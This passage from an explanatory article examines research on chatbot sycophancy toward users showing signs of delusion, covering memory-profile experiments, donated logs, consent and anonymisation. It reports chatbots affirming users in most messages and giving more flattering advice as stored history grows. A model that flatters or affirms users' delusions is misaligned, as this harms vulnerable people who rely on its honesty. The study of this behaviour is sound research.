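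These results are dated, since four of the five models come from the first half of 2025 and the fifth, GPT 5.1, from November 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released several newer models since. GPT 5.1 was the only model that neither kind of history changed significantly, which is encouraging, but it is only one model. The researchers built their profiles with a simple method from earlier research because outsiders can't reach the memory features of commercial chatbots through the API, and those features may work differently.

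Donated logs could extend this experiment beyond two weeks. Researchers could build one memory profile from the first month of a person's log, another from the first six months and a third from the whole log, then ask a current model the same question with each profile. If the advice became steadily more flattering as the profiles covered more time, the accumulated history would be the likely cause, because the question and the model would not have changed.

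### What volunteers can't provide

Moore and colleagues included only participants with signs of delusion, so their study can't show which of the chatbot's habits lead to harm. Chatbots may also affirm people in 65% of their messages to users who come to no harm. A comparison group of equally heavy users without such experiences would help. Others could analyze those users' logs with the codes and software the team has published.

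Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, told Futurism that the findings match the 350 cases people have submitted to his organisation. That suggests the 19 people aren't unusual among those who seek help there. His comment is weaker as independent support for the findings, because his organisation supplied many of the logs.

Recruiting ordinary users in advance would avoid selecting for harm, but it would require many donors. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about seven people in a panel of 10,000. Donors may also donate only part of their history, and five of the 19 logs contain a single conversation. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the team accepts that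 privacy concerns could block one of its proposals.

Consent is the main ethical advantage of donated logs over production traffic, but it isn't complete. The user who died while messaging the chatbot can't have agreed to donate that conversation, so someone else must have. People also write about their partners, children and colleagues. One participant in the Stanford study showed the chatbot objections to its claims from people the participant knew, and nothing suggests that those people knew their words would reach researchers.

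The researchers used software to replace names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones, and they won't release the logs in full. As with Clio's summaries, a description can still identify someone who isn't named. The study's ethics statement covers participants' anonymity but doesn't mention the people they wrote about.
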